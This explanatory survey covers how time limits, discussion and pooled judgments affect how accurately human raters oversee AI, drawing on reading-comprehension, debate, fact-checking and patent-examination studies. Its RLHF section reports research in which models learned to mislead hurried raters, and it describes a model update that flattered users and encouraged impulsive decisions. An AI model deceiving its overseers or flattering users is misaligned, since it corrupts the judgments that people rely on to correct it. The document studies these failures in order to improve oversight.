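# How time limits, discussion and pooled judgments affect human oversight of AI

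## What human oversight asks of raters, and how its limits are measured

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people judge what AI systems write and do, and developers or users act on those judgments. The people who judge are called raters. They include contractors who mark answers as true or false, engineers who review code that a model wrote, and users who decide whether a program may delete a file. Raters are often wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 raters judge 3,957 items from eight datasets of safety-related tasks. Panels of three raters, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the items. The researchers had picked tasks that AI models also find hard, so raters should do better on easier ones.

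One response is to give raters AI tools. Others change only the conditions under which people judge, by giving raters more time for each case, letting them discuss it with each other, or combining their separate judgments.

### Where human judgments enter AI development

The largest use of raters' judgments is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which output a rater would prefer. They then adjust the main model until its outputs score well with the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a rater with limited time thinks it is correct, and whether the reward model predicts the rater's approval. Training optimizes only for the last. If raters tend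 to trust long or assertive answers, the reward model learns this tendency, and the main model scores better by exploiting it. Mistakes that raters make regularly can therefore shape what the model learns to produce, while an occasional slip by one rater does little damage.

The strength of this effect in practice is disputed. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. The raters accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards, though the model had barely become more accurate. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code. They reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward model never saw the story, and that the main model saw so little of it that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. They re-ran only one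 setting, using a newer model and fixing those faults. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared, but they did not repeat the human study. The ratings are still decent evidence that persuasive wrong answers fool hurried people, but they only weakly support the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers at a similar rate.

A milder case did reach the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal for the update, and it thinks the clicks probably contributed to this behavior.

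Evaluation is the second place where human judgments enter, as the same episode shows. Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users, and began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. A wrong judgment at this stage does not change the model, but it misinforms the people who decide whether to release it. Evaluators also use human labels to check automatic graders, so an error in the labels can spread to all the grader's later results.

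Human oversight also includes approving an agent's actions. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, and some agents ask for permission first. A single wrong approval can do irreversible harm, for example by leaking data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and the text of one permission request was changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the figure to explain why an automatic check was replacing manual approval by default. Still, ordinary users of the product approve 97% of requests, so they may not be reading them closely.

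### Measures of rater accuracy

Suppose a rater checks 100 answers that each already have a gold label, a verdict researchers treat as correct. By these labels, 60 answers are correct and 40 are wrong.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label: correct (60) | 54 | 6 |
| Gold label: wrong (40) | 16 | 24 |

The rater's accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label, which here is 54 plus 24 out of 100, or 78%. That number is hard to interpret without the chance level, the accuracy a person could reach without looking at the answers. Tossing a coin would give 50% here. On a question with four options, guessing would give 25%. But accepting every answer in this set would give 60%, so the rater gained 18 points over that strategy by reading the answers.

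The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts as correct, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. "Positive" means approval in this usage, whereas in some other fields it means an alarm. This rate can't be read from accuracy alone, and a high rate affects accuracy least when bad outputs are rare. If the same rater judged 95 correct answers and 5 wrong ones with the same habits, accuracy would rise to 88.5%, while accepting everything would score 95%. Likewise, when nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, a user who approves every request is almost always right but blocks none of the harmful actions. The false-positive rate for the planted commands in Anthropic's test was 86.4%.

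Calibration is the match between how confident a rater is and how often the rater is right. Suppose the rater reported 90% confidence on 50 of the original 100 answers and was right on 40 of them (80%). On the other 50, the rater reported 60% confidence and was right on 38 (76%). The gaps are 10 and 16 points, and the calibration error is their average, 13. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) computes calibration error this way, but with five confidence levels instead of two. Calibration matters because a team with limited time would like to recheck only the doubtful verdicts. A low calibration error does not guarantee that the team can identify them. The rater in this example was right on 78 of the 100 answers, so reporting 78% confidence every time would have been perfectly calibrated but given no hint about which verdicts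 to recheck.

### Accuracy at a given cost

Each way of improving judgment uses rater time. With extra time, one person looks for longer. In deliberation, raters exchange reasons before a final judgment, which occupies at least two people at once. In pooling, several people judge separately and someone combines the results by majority vote or averaging. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters recruited online checked single sentences from a chatbot's answers. One rater was right 75.1% of the time on average, while a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Each rating took about two and a half minutes of paid time, so a pooled verdict took around 13 minutes. Whether the gain of 5.5 percentage points justifies the extra time depends on how many sentences still need checking.

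A measure of human accuracy therefore means little unless it states how much time raters spent. The reach of oversight is the range of tasks on which human judgments are accurate enough to rely on, given the rater time available. Let A(c) be the accuracy people achieve on an output when they spend c hours checking it. The output is within reach if A(c) meets the required standard for some c that the overseers can spare. With a total of B hours to check N outputs, raters can spend an average of B/N hours on each.

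The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has argued that scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that keep working as the systems become more capable) is largely a problem of limited human time. People could judge any one of an AI system's actions if they investigated for long enough, but the system takes too many actions for them to do this for all of them. An oversight method should therefore achieve the same quality of judgment in less human time, or better judgment in the same time. Work on scalable oversight usually starts from a different case, in which a very powerful system's actions have subtle properties that people cannot understand. Shlegeris accepts that such cases exist but considers them less central.

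Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 changes a week and a reviewer needs five hours to be sure that a change hides no security hole. Reviewing every change fully would take 5,000 hours a week, but two full-time reviewers have only 80 hours between them, or under five minutes per change. They have the skill to check any of the changes, but not the time to check them all. Delay can also hurt, because an agent is idle while it waits for approval, and training works less well when its labels arrive late.

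One doubt is what it means for a rater to understand a single action, since a left turn in a maze, for example, is good or bad only as part of the whole route. Shlegeris answers that the rater doesn't need to know the best action, only how well a given piece of work serves its purpose. This assumes that people can break the work into pieces that each have a purpose, which fits a code change better than a turn in a maze.

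The term "scalable oversight" has had two meanings for years. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces them to a 2016 definition, about making effective use of limited human oversight, and a 2022 definition, about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The paper reports no known literature on scaling human oversight itself to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated research. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight", partly because "scalable" might refer to the number of inputs. The volume problem is no longer hypothetical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky and reversible the action is.

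People could not settle whether some outputs are good, however long they looked. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably makes moves that the best human players could not reliably recognise as good. The final score settles the question in Go, but most work has no final score. Jain and colleagues mention moral questions as a domain where there may be no good way to obtain gold labels. In such cases A(c) levels off below the required standard, and more hours from the same people do not raise it. Pooling their judgments is also unlikely to help if every rater lacks the same piece of knowledge.

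If finding the flaw in a very subtle action would take more hours than the entire project can pay for, it doesn't help overseers that a larger budget would have found it. But developers will never spend anything close to the whole budget on one action, so many actions will go unchecked even though the project could pay to check any one of them. Shlegeris predicts that much of the danger from early transformative systems will come from such actions, assuming those systems are not much smarter than people. Making human time cheaper or better organised will help less as a system's abilities move further beyond its reviewers'.

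### The sandwiching design

It is hard to test whether a method lets raters oversee work they otherwise couldn't, because where raters cannot tell good outputs from bad, the researchers usually cannot either. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Bowman and colleagues turned it into a full experimental design and tried a simplified version.

The experimenters look for a task on which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some knowledge or skill they would need to do it reliably or to check someone else's attempt. The model has most of that knowledge or skill but does not reliably use it as people want. The experts can do the task and judge how well it was done. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model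 and are not allowed to consult clinicians or the medical literature. They may question the model, retrain it or divide the work among themselves, and they stop when they are convinced that it performs well. The experts join only at that point, to compare the result with what a model achieves under careful expert supervision.

Success requires that the non-experts match the experts and have good grounds for believing they have, since nobody will be available to confirm it once models surpass every expert. The aim is a method that works at the first attempt on many different tasks, without correction by experts. Cotra also wanted evidence that the human work would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times larger, or if each piece of work took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate.

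Researchers can also create the lower layer artificially by giving ordinary readers too little time or only part of a text. Bowman and colleagues did this with a time limit in one of their two tasks. Readers with the whole text and no time limit serve as the experts. This method is cheap and fits Shlegeris's picture well. It is less informative about raters who lack knowledge, because a reader who is short of time at least knows what reading the rest would involve.

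### When the gold label is another human judgment

Every measure so far depends on the gold label. Sometimes the label records a fact, such as whether a file has a valid format. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends direct measurement or one careful annotator for such facts, and several raters for matters people disagree on, such as harmfulness or tone. But very often the gold label is a human judgment made under better conditions. Wen and colleagues say that true correctness typically comes from experts without a time limit, often several together. The answers to their story questions came from three to five people who read with no time limit. Even their programming task, where a program passes or fails a set of tests, depended on tests that people had written.

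In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the gold label was the majority verdict of three raters with special training in verification. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers describes the project as a sandwich, with ordinary raters below the AI fact-checker and expert fact-checkers above it. Because the trained raters' majority defines the right answer, it scores 100% by construction. The researchers checked some of these labels and found them very accurate, but the 75.1% and 80.6% are still rates of agreement with that majority.

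Errors in gold labels can make raters look either less or more accurate than they are. Shi and colleagues included only datasets with at least 90% label accuracy, a fairly strict rule for the field. Suppose a task has two possible answers and exactly 90% of its gold labels are right. If a rater's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, a flawless rater scores 90%, and a rater who is truly right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The real difference of 20 points shrinks to 16. But if the rater and the labellers are fooled by the same misleading items, a rater who is truly right 90% of the time can score 100%.

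Many gold labels were made by giving people extra time and pooling their judgments. When raters with more time agree better with labels from people who had unlimited time, some of the gain may only show that people who read slowly tend to reach the same answers, right or wrong. This is a small concern when a patient reader can find the answer in the text, but a larger one on tasks where careful people make the same mistakes.

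The label may not come from a person. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that in its own benchmark of contract review, people labelled 15 of the 54 directories and a model tuned to human scores labelled the other 39, so most of the benchmark measures agreement with that model. Labels in training data often aren't checked at all. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most major papers on RLHF do not report how often their raters agreed with one another.

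*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes how researchers' conclusions depend on what they know about the raters' errors. The rater in the table accepted 70 answers out of 100. If raters hardly ever err, about 70% of the answers are correct. If a sample of settled cases has shown that this rater accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the true share of correct answers, s, satisfies 0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.7, so s = 60%. If nobody knows the rater's error rates, researchers generally cannot tell 60% from 70% with one verdict per answer, however many answers the rater judges. They must then add assumptions, or collect repeated ratings and have someone settle the disagreements.

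## What one rater gains from more time

The most direct way to improve a rater's judgment is to give the rater more time. People make more mistakes when they decide faster, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy tradeoff. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes it in insects, rodents and primates. But many of the laboratory tasks in this research take only a few seconds, and an overseer needs to know what a rater gains from another minute or hour. Reading tests come closer to measuring this. A patient reader can find the answer to a question about a story, and experimenters can control how long each person sees the text.

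### Forty-five seconds against an unhurried reading

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about long English texts. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). Most are science fiction stories, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. The question writers had read the whole text and earned a bonus for every clear question that most hurried readers got wrong.

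A pool of 45 crowdworkers, who had passed a reading test, then answered the questions in two ways. In the timed version, a rater read the question and its options without a time limit, then pressed a button to reveal the text. The rater could skim the text or search it for keywords for 40 seconds before it disappeared, and then had five more seconds to choose an answer. Five raters answered each question this way. In the untimed version, a rater received one text with all 20 of its questions and worked through them with no time limit, usually for 50 to 60 minutes. Three or five raters answered each question in this version.

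Single timed raters were right 48.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Single untimed raters matched the gold label 91.2% of the time, a gain of 43 percentage points, which is far larger than any other in this section.

Human performance on QuALITY is often reported as a higher figure, 93.5%. This figure comes from a majority vote of three new raters on a sample of 367 questions, so it combines the effect of more time with the effect of pooling. The majority vote was correct on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. A question counted as hard if most of the timed raters had answered it incorrectly.

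The timed raters also improved without extra time, scoring 39.5% in the first round of the project and 58.4% in the last, with the same 45-second limit throughout. Pang and colleagues think the raters had worked out better ways to search. The questions changed from round to round, so practice may not explain the whole rise, but the writers were getting feedback on how to make them harder for hurried readers, which should have pushed scores down. Raters got 83.8% right on questions the researchers added that a quick search could answer, such as who spoke a certain line.

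### What the 43 points include

The hard half of QuALITY is a poor measure of the value of time, because the researchers picked those questions on the basis that most timed raters got them wrong. At most two of the five timed raters can have answered any hard question correctly, so the timed score on that half had to be low.

Some of that is luck. Suppose all the questions were equally difficult, and every timed rater had a 48.2% chance of answering each one correctly. On about 53% of the questions, at least three of the five raters would still be wrong, so those questions would count as hard. The timed raters would score about 31% on them, but five new raters with the same 45 seconds would average 48.2%. Comparing an untimed group with the original raters would therefore overstate its gain by about 17 points.

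The hard half is harder for reasons beyond bad luck, since new untimed raters and the language models of the time also did worse on it. But the full set gives the fairer estimate of what time adds. Even that estimate is probably too high for ordinary questions about a text, because a bonus encouraged the writers to produce questions that a quick search could not answer.

The 91.2% is also slightly inflated, because the untimed raters' own answers helped determine the gold label and the researchers dropped raters who fell below 75%.

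The larger caution is that untimed answers cost more. An untimed rater spent 50 to 60 minutes on 20 questions, about three minutes each. A timed rater needed 11 or 12 minutes for ten questions, including reading time. With bonuses, the project paid about 33 cents for a timed answer and 73 cents for an untimed one, so accuracy rose from 48% to 91% for a little over twice the money.

It was a bargain because one reading served 20 questions. Bowman and colleagues, who used the same texts, put an ordinary reading at 15 to 30 minutes. Suppose it takes 20 minutes, and each answer takes another minute and three quarters. Twenty questions then cost 55 minutes, or 2.75 minutes each, but a rater with only one question to answer would need almost 22 minutes for it. In general, if reading takes R minutes, each answer takes q minutes and n questions share the text, then

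cost per judgment = R/n + q.

The same should apply to reviewing AI outputs. A reviewer who checks twenty changes to one program has to learn the program only once. If the changes belong to twenty unfamiliar programs, the reviewer has to learn each one, and will check far fewer changes with the same skill and patience.

### Longer limits that changed little

QuALITY compares 45 seconds with a full reading, but tests nothing in between. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried some slightly longer limits in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They mainly studied debate, a proposed oversight method in which a judge hears arguments for competing answers and decides between them. They took questions from a draft of QuALITY and kept two options for each, the right one and a tempting wrong one. Hired writers with access to the whole story argued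 for one option in at most 500 characters and picked up to three short quotations to support it. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended.

In the main experiment, 194 crowdworkers acted as judges, with 90 seconds to look at the story and another 30 to settle on an answer. They judged some questions with the story alone, some with the quotations added, and some with quotations and arguments. The arguments gave no clear benefit, but the quotations helped. With the story alone, judges answered 62.5% to 70.2% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. With quotations, the range was 72.3% to 74.0%. Judges also finished faster with quotations, in a median of 54 seconds instead of 69.

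The researchers had tested different time limits in a pilot with another group of judges. Judges had 60 seconds per question in the first round. In the second round, half the questions had a 90-second limit, and in the third, half had 90 seconds and half had 120. Accuracy hardly changed, and judges were if anything slightly worse at 120 seconds than at 90. The longer limits came in later rounds, so practice should have made them look more helpful than they were, which strengthens the evidence that extra time helped little. The small gains appeared mostly when judges had only the story to look at.

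Two further results support the same conclusion, but both are weaker evidence than they seem. Most judges in the main experiment submitted an answer before their 90 seconds ran out, and judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. The second result compares different people, and a slow judge may be either careful or struggling. If the group contains both kinds, the correlation between time and accuracy can be zero even though each person would do better with more time.

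The pay encouraged judges to finish early. A judge earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, which Parrish and colleagues estimate at $16.40 an hour for someone who is right 65% of the time. At that rate, 30 seconds of work is worth about 14 cents. Spending another 30 seconds on a question would pay better than moving on only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about 34 percentage points. Very few questions can have offered a gain that large.

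The follow-up *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges much more time, up to five minutes per judgment, and added a round of counter-arguments. The 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, could abstain. With the story and quotations but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% of the time, and abstained on the rest. They then judged each question a second time, again with up to five minutes, and were still right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy was no higher when judges saw arguments and counter-arguments.

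Changing the incentives had a larger effect. When the researchers altered the bonuses so that judges could expect to gain by answering only if they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers fell from 17.1% to 13.7%. But judges also abstained on 23.0% of questions, up from 8.0%, and answered fewer correctly.

In the pilot for the follow-up, judges had five minutes available, but the better ones spent a median of just under two minutes with the story. An experiment that raises the time limit may therefore not increase the time people spend. Anyone who wants careful judgment has to reward raters for care as well as allow them more time.

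### The same person at three moments

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) recorded the same person's judgment of the same question three times, which avoided the problem of comparing fast people with slow people.

In an estimation task, people gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. One question was whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They answered after 15 seconds and could revise their answer during the next 60 seconds and again during another 180, a total of at most four and a quarter minutes. In a fact-checking task, people judged whether a statement about US politics was true, and they could use a search engine. The periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, or at most eight minutes in total. The participants were volunteers who wanted to get better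 at judging probabilities, and they made about 26,500 judgments.

The last judgments were more accurate on average than the first, but the difference was smaller than Evans and colleagues had hoped. They measured error by squaring the distance between the probability a person gave and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The average squared error of the slow judgments, which gives a rough idea of how people did at the end, was 0.216 in the estimation task and 0.242 in fact-checking.

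Volunteers who had eight minutes and a search engine to check facts probably knew a fair amount but were overconfident. Their squared error was barely better than that of someone who says 50% every time, but squared error penalises confident mistakes heavily, and their typical judgment was about 37 points away from 50%. Someone who always gives 87% to the answer they favour and is right 70% of the time would have a squared error of about 0.24, almost exactly the fact-checking result. If they said 70% each time instead, their error would be 0.21.

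Extra time may also have made raters more confident without making them much more accurate. Many began near 50% and moved towards a confident answer over time, some towards the truth and some away from it. An overseer who uses stated confidence to decide what to recheck might then recheck fewer correct answers but also miss more wrong ones.

The gains were small partly because people could stop early, so some "slow" judgments took less than 30 seconds. Evans and colleagues also think they chose the wrong kind of task. Many questions were so easy that people answered with near certainty, and many others were so hard that people stayed close to 50%. More time can't help much with either. Suppose 40% of questions are easy and people get 95% of them right from the start, while another 40% are so hard that people get half of them right however long they think. If more time raises accuracy on the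 remaining 20% from 55% to 85%, a gain of 30 points, average accuracy rises by only 6 points, from 69% to 75%.

Experiments on news headlines show a similarly modest effect. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people sorted true headlines from false ones with 69.6% accuracy under time pressure and 72.7% without it. They were equally ready to call a headline true in both conditions. A headline takes a second or two to read, so raters have all the evidence almost at once, and extra time only lets them think longer.

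### A curve with a flat start

Extra time raised accuracy by 43 points in QuALITY but by almost nothing in the debate experiments, which used the same sort of questions. These results are consistent if accuracy doesn't rise steadily with time.

A rater who opens a long story can learn some things quickly by skimming or searching for a name, and can rule out an implausible option. After that the rater may be stuck, because the passage that decides the question uses words the rater doesn't know to search for, and the rater is unlikely to find it in another 30 seconds of skimming. Accuracy starts to climb once the rater has time to read properly, and levels off once the rater has read everything relevant to the question. The remaining mistakes come from misreading, ambiguity or carelessness.

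QuALITY supports this account. Untimed raters judged that roughly three quarters of the questions required less than a third of the text, so the hard part was finding the right passage. That would also explain why a few quotations helped the judges in the debate study more than an extra minute did.

Similarly, unaided readers in Bowman and colleagues' experiment scored 48.6% with five minutes per question, almost the same as QuALITY's raters after 45 seconds. That average excludes one unusually fast reader who reached 89% in the same five minutes, so the time needed before accuracy starts to rise depends on the person.

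The studies differ in ways that make raw percentages misleading, starting with the chance level (25% with four options, 50% with two). A crude correction assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses at random, and it estimates the share of questions on which the rater knew:

share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

| Raters | Time with the text | Options | Accuracy | Share known |
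|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, timed | 40 seconds | 4 | 48.2% | 31% |
| Parrish and colleagues, story only | up to 90 seconds | 2 | 62.5–70.2% | 25–40% |
| Bowman and colleagues, unaided | up to 5 minutes | 4 | 48.6% | 31% |
| Pang and colleagues, untimed | about an hour for 20 questions | 4 | 91.2% | 88% |

After this correction, the three groups with time limits performed about equally well, and the two-option judges only appeared to do better. The correction is rough because a tempting wrong option attracts more than its share of guesses. The raters also came from different pools, with different screening, practice and pay. The apparent lack of improvement between 45 seconds and five minutes therefore comes from comparing different groups, and no experiment in the table tested the same people across that range.

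Experimental psychologists already fit curves of this kind to very quick decisions. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, a study of how people process Mandarin, uses an equation with a starting period at chance, a rise, and a final level. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* has a version that begins at the chance rate and approaches 100%. Raters often begin above chance, because they can skim, and level off below 100%, so an illustration for oversight needs two changes. Let A(t) be a rater's accuracy after t minutes:

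A(t) = s, when t is no more than d

A(t) = s + (m − s)(1 − e^(−(t − d)/k)), when t is more than d

Here s is the accuracy a rater reaches by skimming, d is the delay before more time starts to help, and m is the level at which accuracy stops rising. After that delay, every k minutes closes about 63% of the remaining gap to m.

In an example with one question about one long story, s = 48% and m = 91% come from QuALITY, while d = 5 minutes and k = 8 minutes are guesses.

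| Minutes | Accuracy | Gain from one more minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | none |
| 5 | 48% | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 68% | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 84% | 0.8 points |
| 30 | 89% | 0.2 points |

These numbers illustrate the shape of the curve and aren't meant for planning. A small trial that gives raters two minutes instead of one may find no benefit, and the team may conclude that extra time doesn't help, when the gains would have started with more time. A team that sees a large gain between five and ten minutes also can't expect the same gain between 20 and 25.

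Different ways of helping a rater also affect different parameters. Better search habits raise s, as they seem to have done over the rounds of QuALITY, and pointing the rater to the relevant passage shortens d. Neither necessarily changes m, the accuracy a rater reaches with unlimited time, and on some tasks the problem is a low m.

### When the rater lacks the knowledge

More time can help a rater answer questions about a short story, because everything needed is in the text. It may not be enough for a rater with no medical training to interpret a description of symptoms, even if the description includes all the facts of the case.

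In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) gave 5,000 American adults one case each, described in fewer than 50 simple words. Participants named up to three likely diagnoses and decided how urgently the patient needed care. They then searched the internet however they liked, for an average of 12 minutes, and answered again.

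The share who named the correct diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%, but judgments of urgency did not improve (74.5% before, 74.1% after). Twenty-one primary care doctors who looked at the same cases without the internet gave the correct diagnosis 95.7% of the time. Although twelve minutes is a long time to spend on a 50-word case, it closed less than a tenth of the gap with the doctors in diagnostic accuracy.

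The average moved so little because about 85% of participants kept their original diagnosis. Another 9.6% changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but 5.4% changed from right to wrong, which cancelled more than half of the benefit. Average confidence did not change.

The study had no comparison group that thought for 12 minutes without searching. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some may not have tried very hard. The cases and gold labels came from two doctors, whose training resembled that of the doctors they tested. These limits seem too small to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

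But people without training can sometimes gain from a search. In *Patients’ Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information*, a smaller experiment on minor ailments, 155 people gave a first diagnosis and then searched the internet, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 44%. It seems that for some conditions, a description of the symptoms leads straight to a page that names the illness, while for others the searcher finds a dozen candidates and needs a doctor's judgment to choose among them. In the formula, a search can raise m when people can look up and recognise the knowledge they lack.

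Another 34 people in that experiment thought they recognised the condition and didn't search at all, but only nine were right. If raters decide for themselves when to take more time, they will spend too little on some of the cases that most need it.

### When the evidence misleads

A rater with more time usually gathers more evidence as well as thinking more, and that evidence may be bad. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* reports that, in earlier research, people usually got better at spotting misinformation when they stopped to think. Searching for more information has a less reassuring record.

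*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with popular news articles, most of them only a day or two old. Professional fact-checkers rated each article, and their most common verdict served as the gold label. In one experiment, the researchers randomly chose some people and encouraged them to search online before judging. This extra checking raised the share of false or misleading articles that people rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% to about 36%.

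The effect persisted when the design changed. When people first judged an article without searching and then searched and judged it again, belief in false articles rose by 7.1 points. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false switched to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false. The rise was 6.6 points in a repeat with the same articles several months later, when more corrections should have been available, and 6.7 points with articles about COVID-19.

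To find out why, the researchers recorded people's Google results in a final experiment, where the overall rise was 10.7 points. The effect was concentrated among people whose results included unreliable news sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched. The link with site reliability is a correlation, because people's search terms influenced their results.

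The wording of a search greatly affected whether it returned unreliable sources. One false article described an "engineered famine", a phrase that reputable outlets had little reason to use. No searches for "famine" without the word "engineered" returned unreliable sites, but 63% of those with it did. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. A rater who checks an AI system's claim by searching for its exact wording could likewise find unreliable sources and think the claim had independent support.

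This finding is uncertain partly because the fact-checkers agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the "false" labels are debatable. Search engines have also changed since the experiments, which took place between late 2019 and late 2021. Searching does not always mislead people, and what they find seems to matter more than whether they search. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos, and searching afterwards lowered the credibility they gave to the videos.

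Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the experiment where it raised belief in false ones by 5.7. Aslett and colleagues found this mainly for true articles from little-known or low-quality outlets, which readers would otherwise have had reason to doubt. So if most of the articles raters check are true, searching could raise their overall accuracy even as they accept more false ones.

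## Time limits in professional review and in checking AI agents

Researchers set the time limit for each judgment in an experiment, but at work the limit usually depends on the workload. Reviewers have less time for each output when more arrive.

### When output grows faster than review time

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a week, L the reviewer time that one proper review takes, and C the total reviewer time available that week. Reviewers can check everything properly only if

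V × L ≤ C.

When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some outputs or check each one less thoroughly. If a share p of outputs contain an error and reviewers detect a share d of those errors, then V × p × (1 − d) errors get through each week. A large increase in outputs both raises V and lowers d.

Suppose an office receives 100 technical reports a week. Each takes 30 minutes to review properly, and the reviewers have exactly the 50 hours they need. One report in ten contains a serious error, and a proper review finds 80% of these errors. The report writers then start using AI and submit 1,000 reports a week, with errors just as common as before.

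| | Reports | Reviewer hours | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| After, with ten times the reviewers | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 20 |
| After, reviewing a random tenth properly | 1,000 | 50 | 8 | 92 |
| After, giving every report three minutes | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 70 |

If output grows tenfold and the reviewers check a random tenth of the reports, passing the rest unread, undetected errors grow 46-fold. The office may not notice, because its reviewers still find eight errors a week. The last row assumes that reviewers can find 30% of the errors in three minutes. If accuracy starts to rise only after a longer look, as it seems to with long texts, they might find almost none in that time.

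More accurate AI would help, but with reviewers checking one report in ten, the share of reports containing an error would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2% to bring missed errors back to two a week. The office could also refuse to use unreviewed reports. Missed errors would then stay at two a week, but the backlog would grow by 900 reports a week.

Continued growth is harder to deal with than a single jump. By Naito's formula, if the workload grows by 30% a year and reviewer time does not otherwise grow, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody knows whether such growth would last. Sudden surges have happened, though. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting.

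V also depends on how much of a system's work people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours per application

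The inequality does not determine how much worse people judge when they have less time per item. The best evidence from a real workplace comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office.

A patent examiner reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications (the prior art), and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. This takes 19 hours on average, including correspondence with the applicant. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot give a reason for rejecting the application must grant the patent. An examiner who runs out of time is therefore more likely to approve the application.

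The office sets an expected number of hours for each application and cuts it by roughly 10 to 15% each time an examiner moves up a pay grade. For applications about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest, they get 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions as a natural experiment. They matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, to about 9,000 examiners and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within small groups of examiners in the same field, so a promoted examiner should not receive better applications than before.

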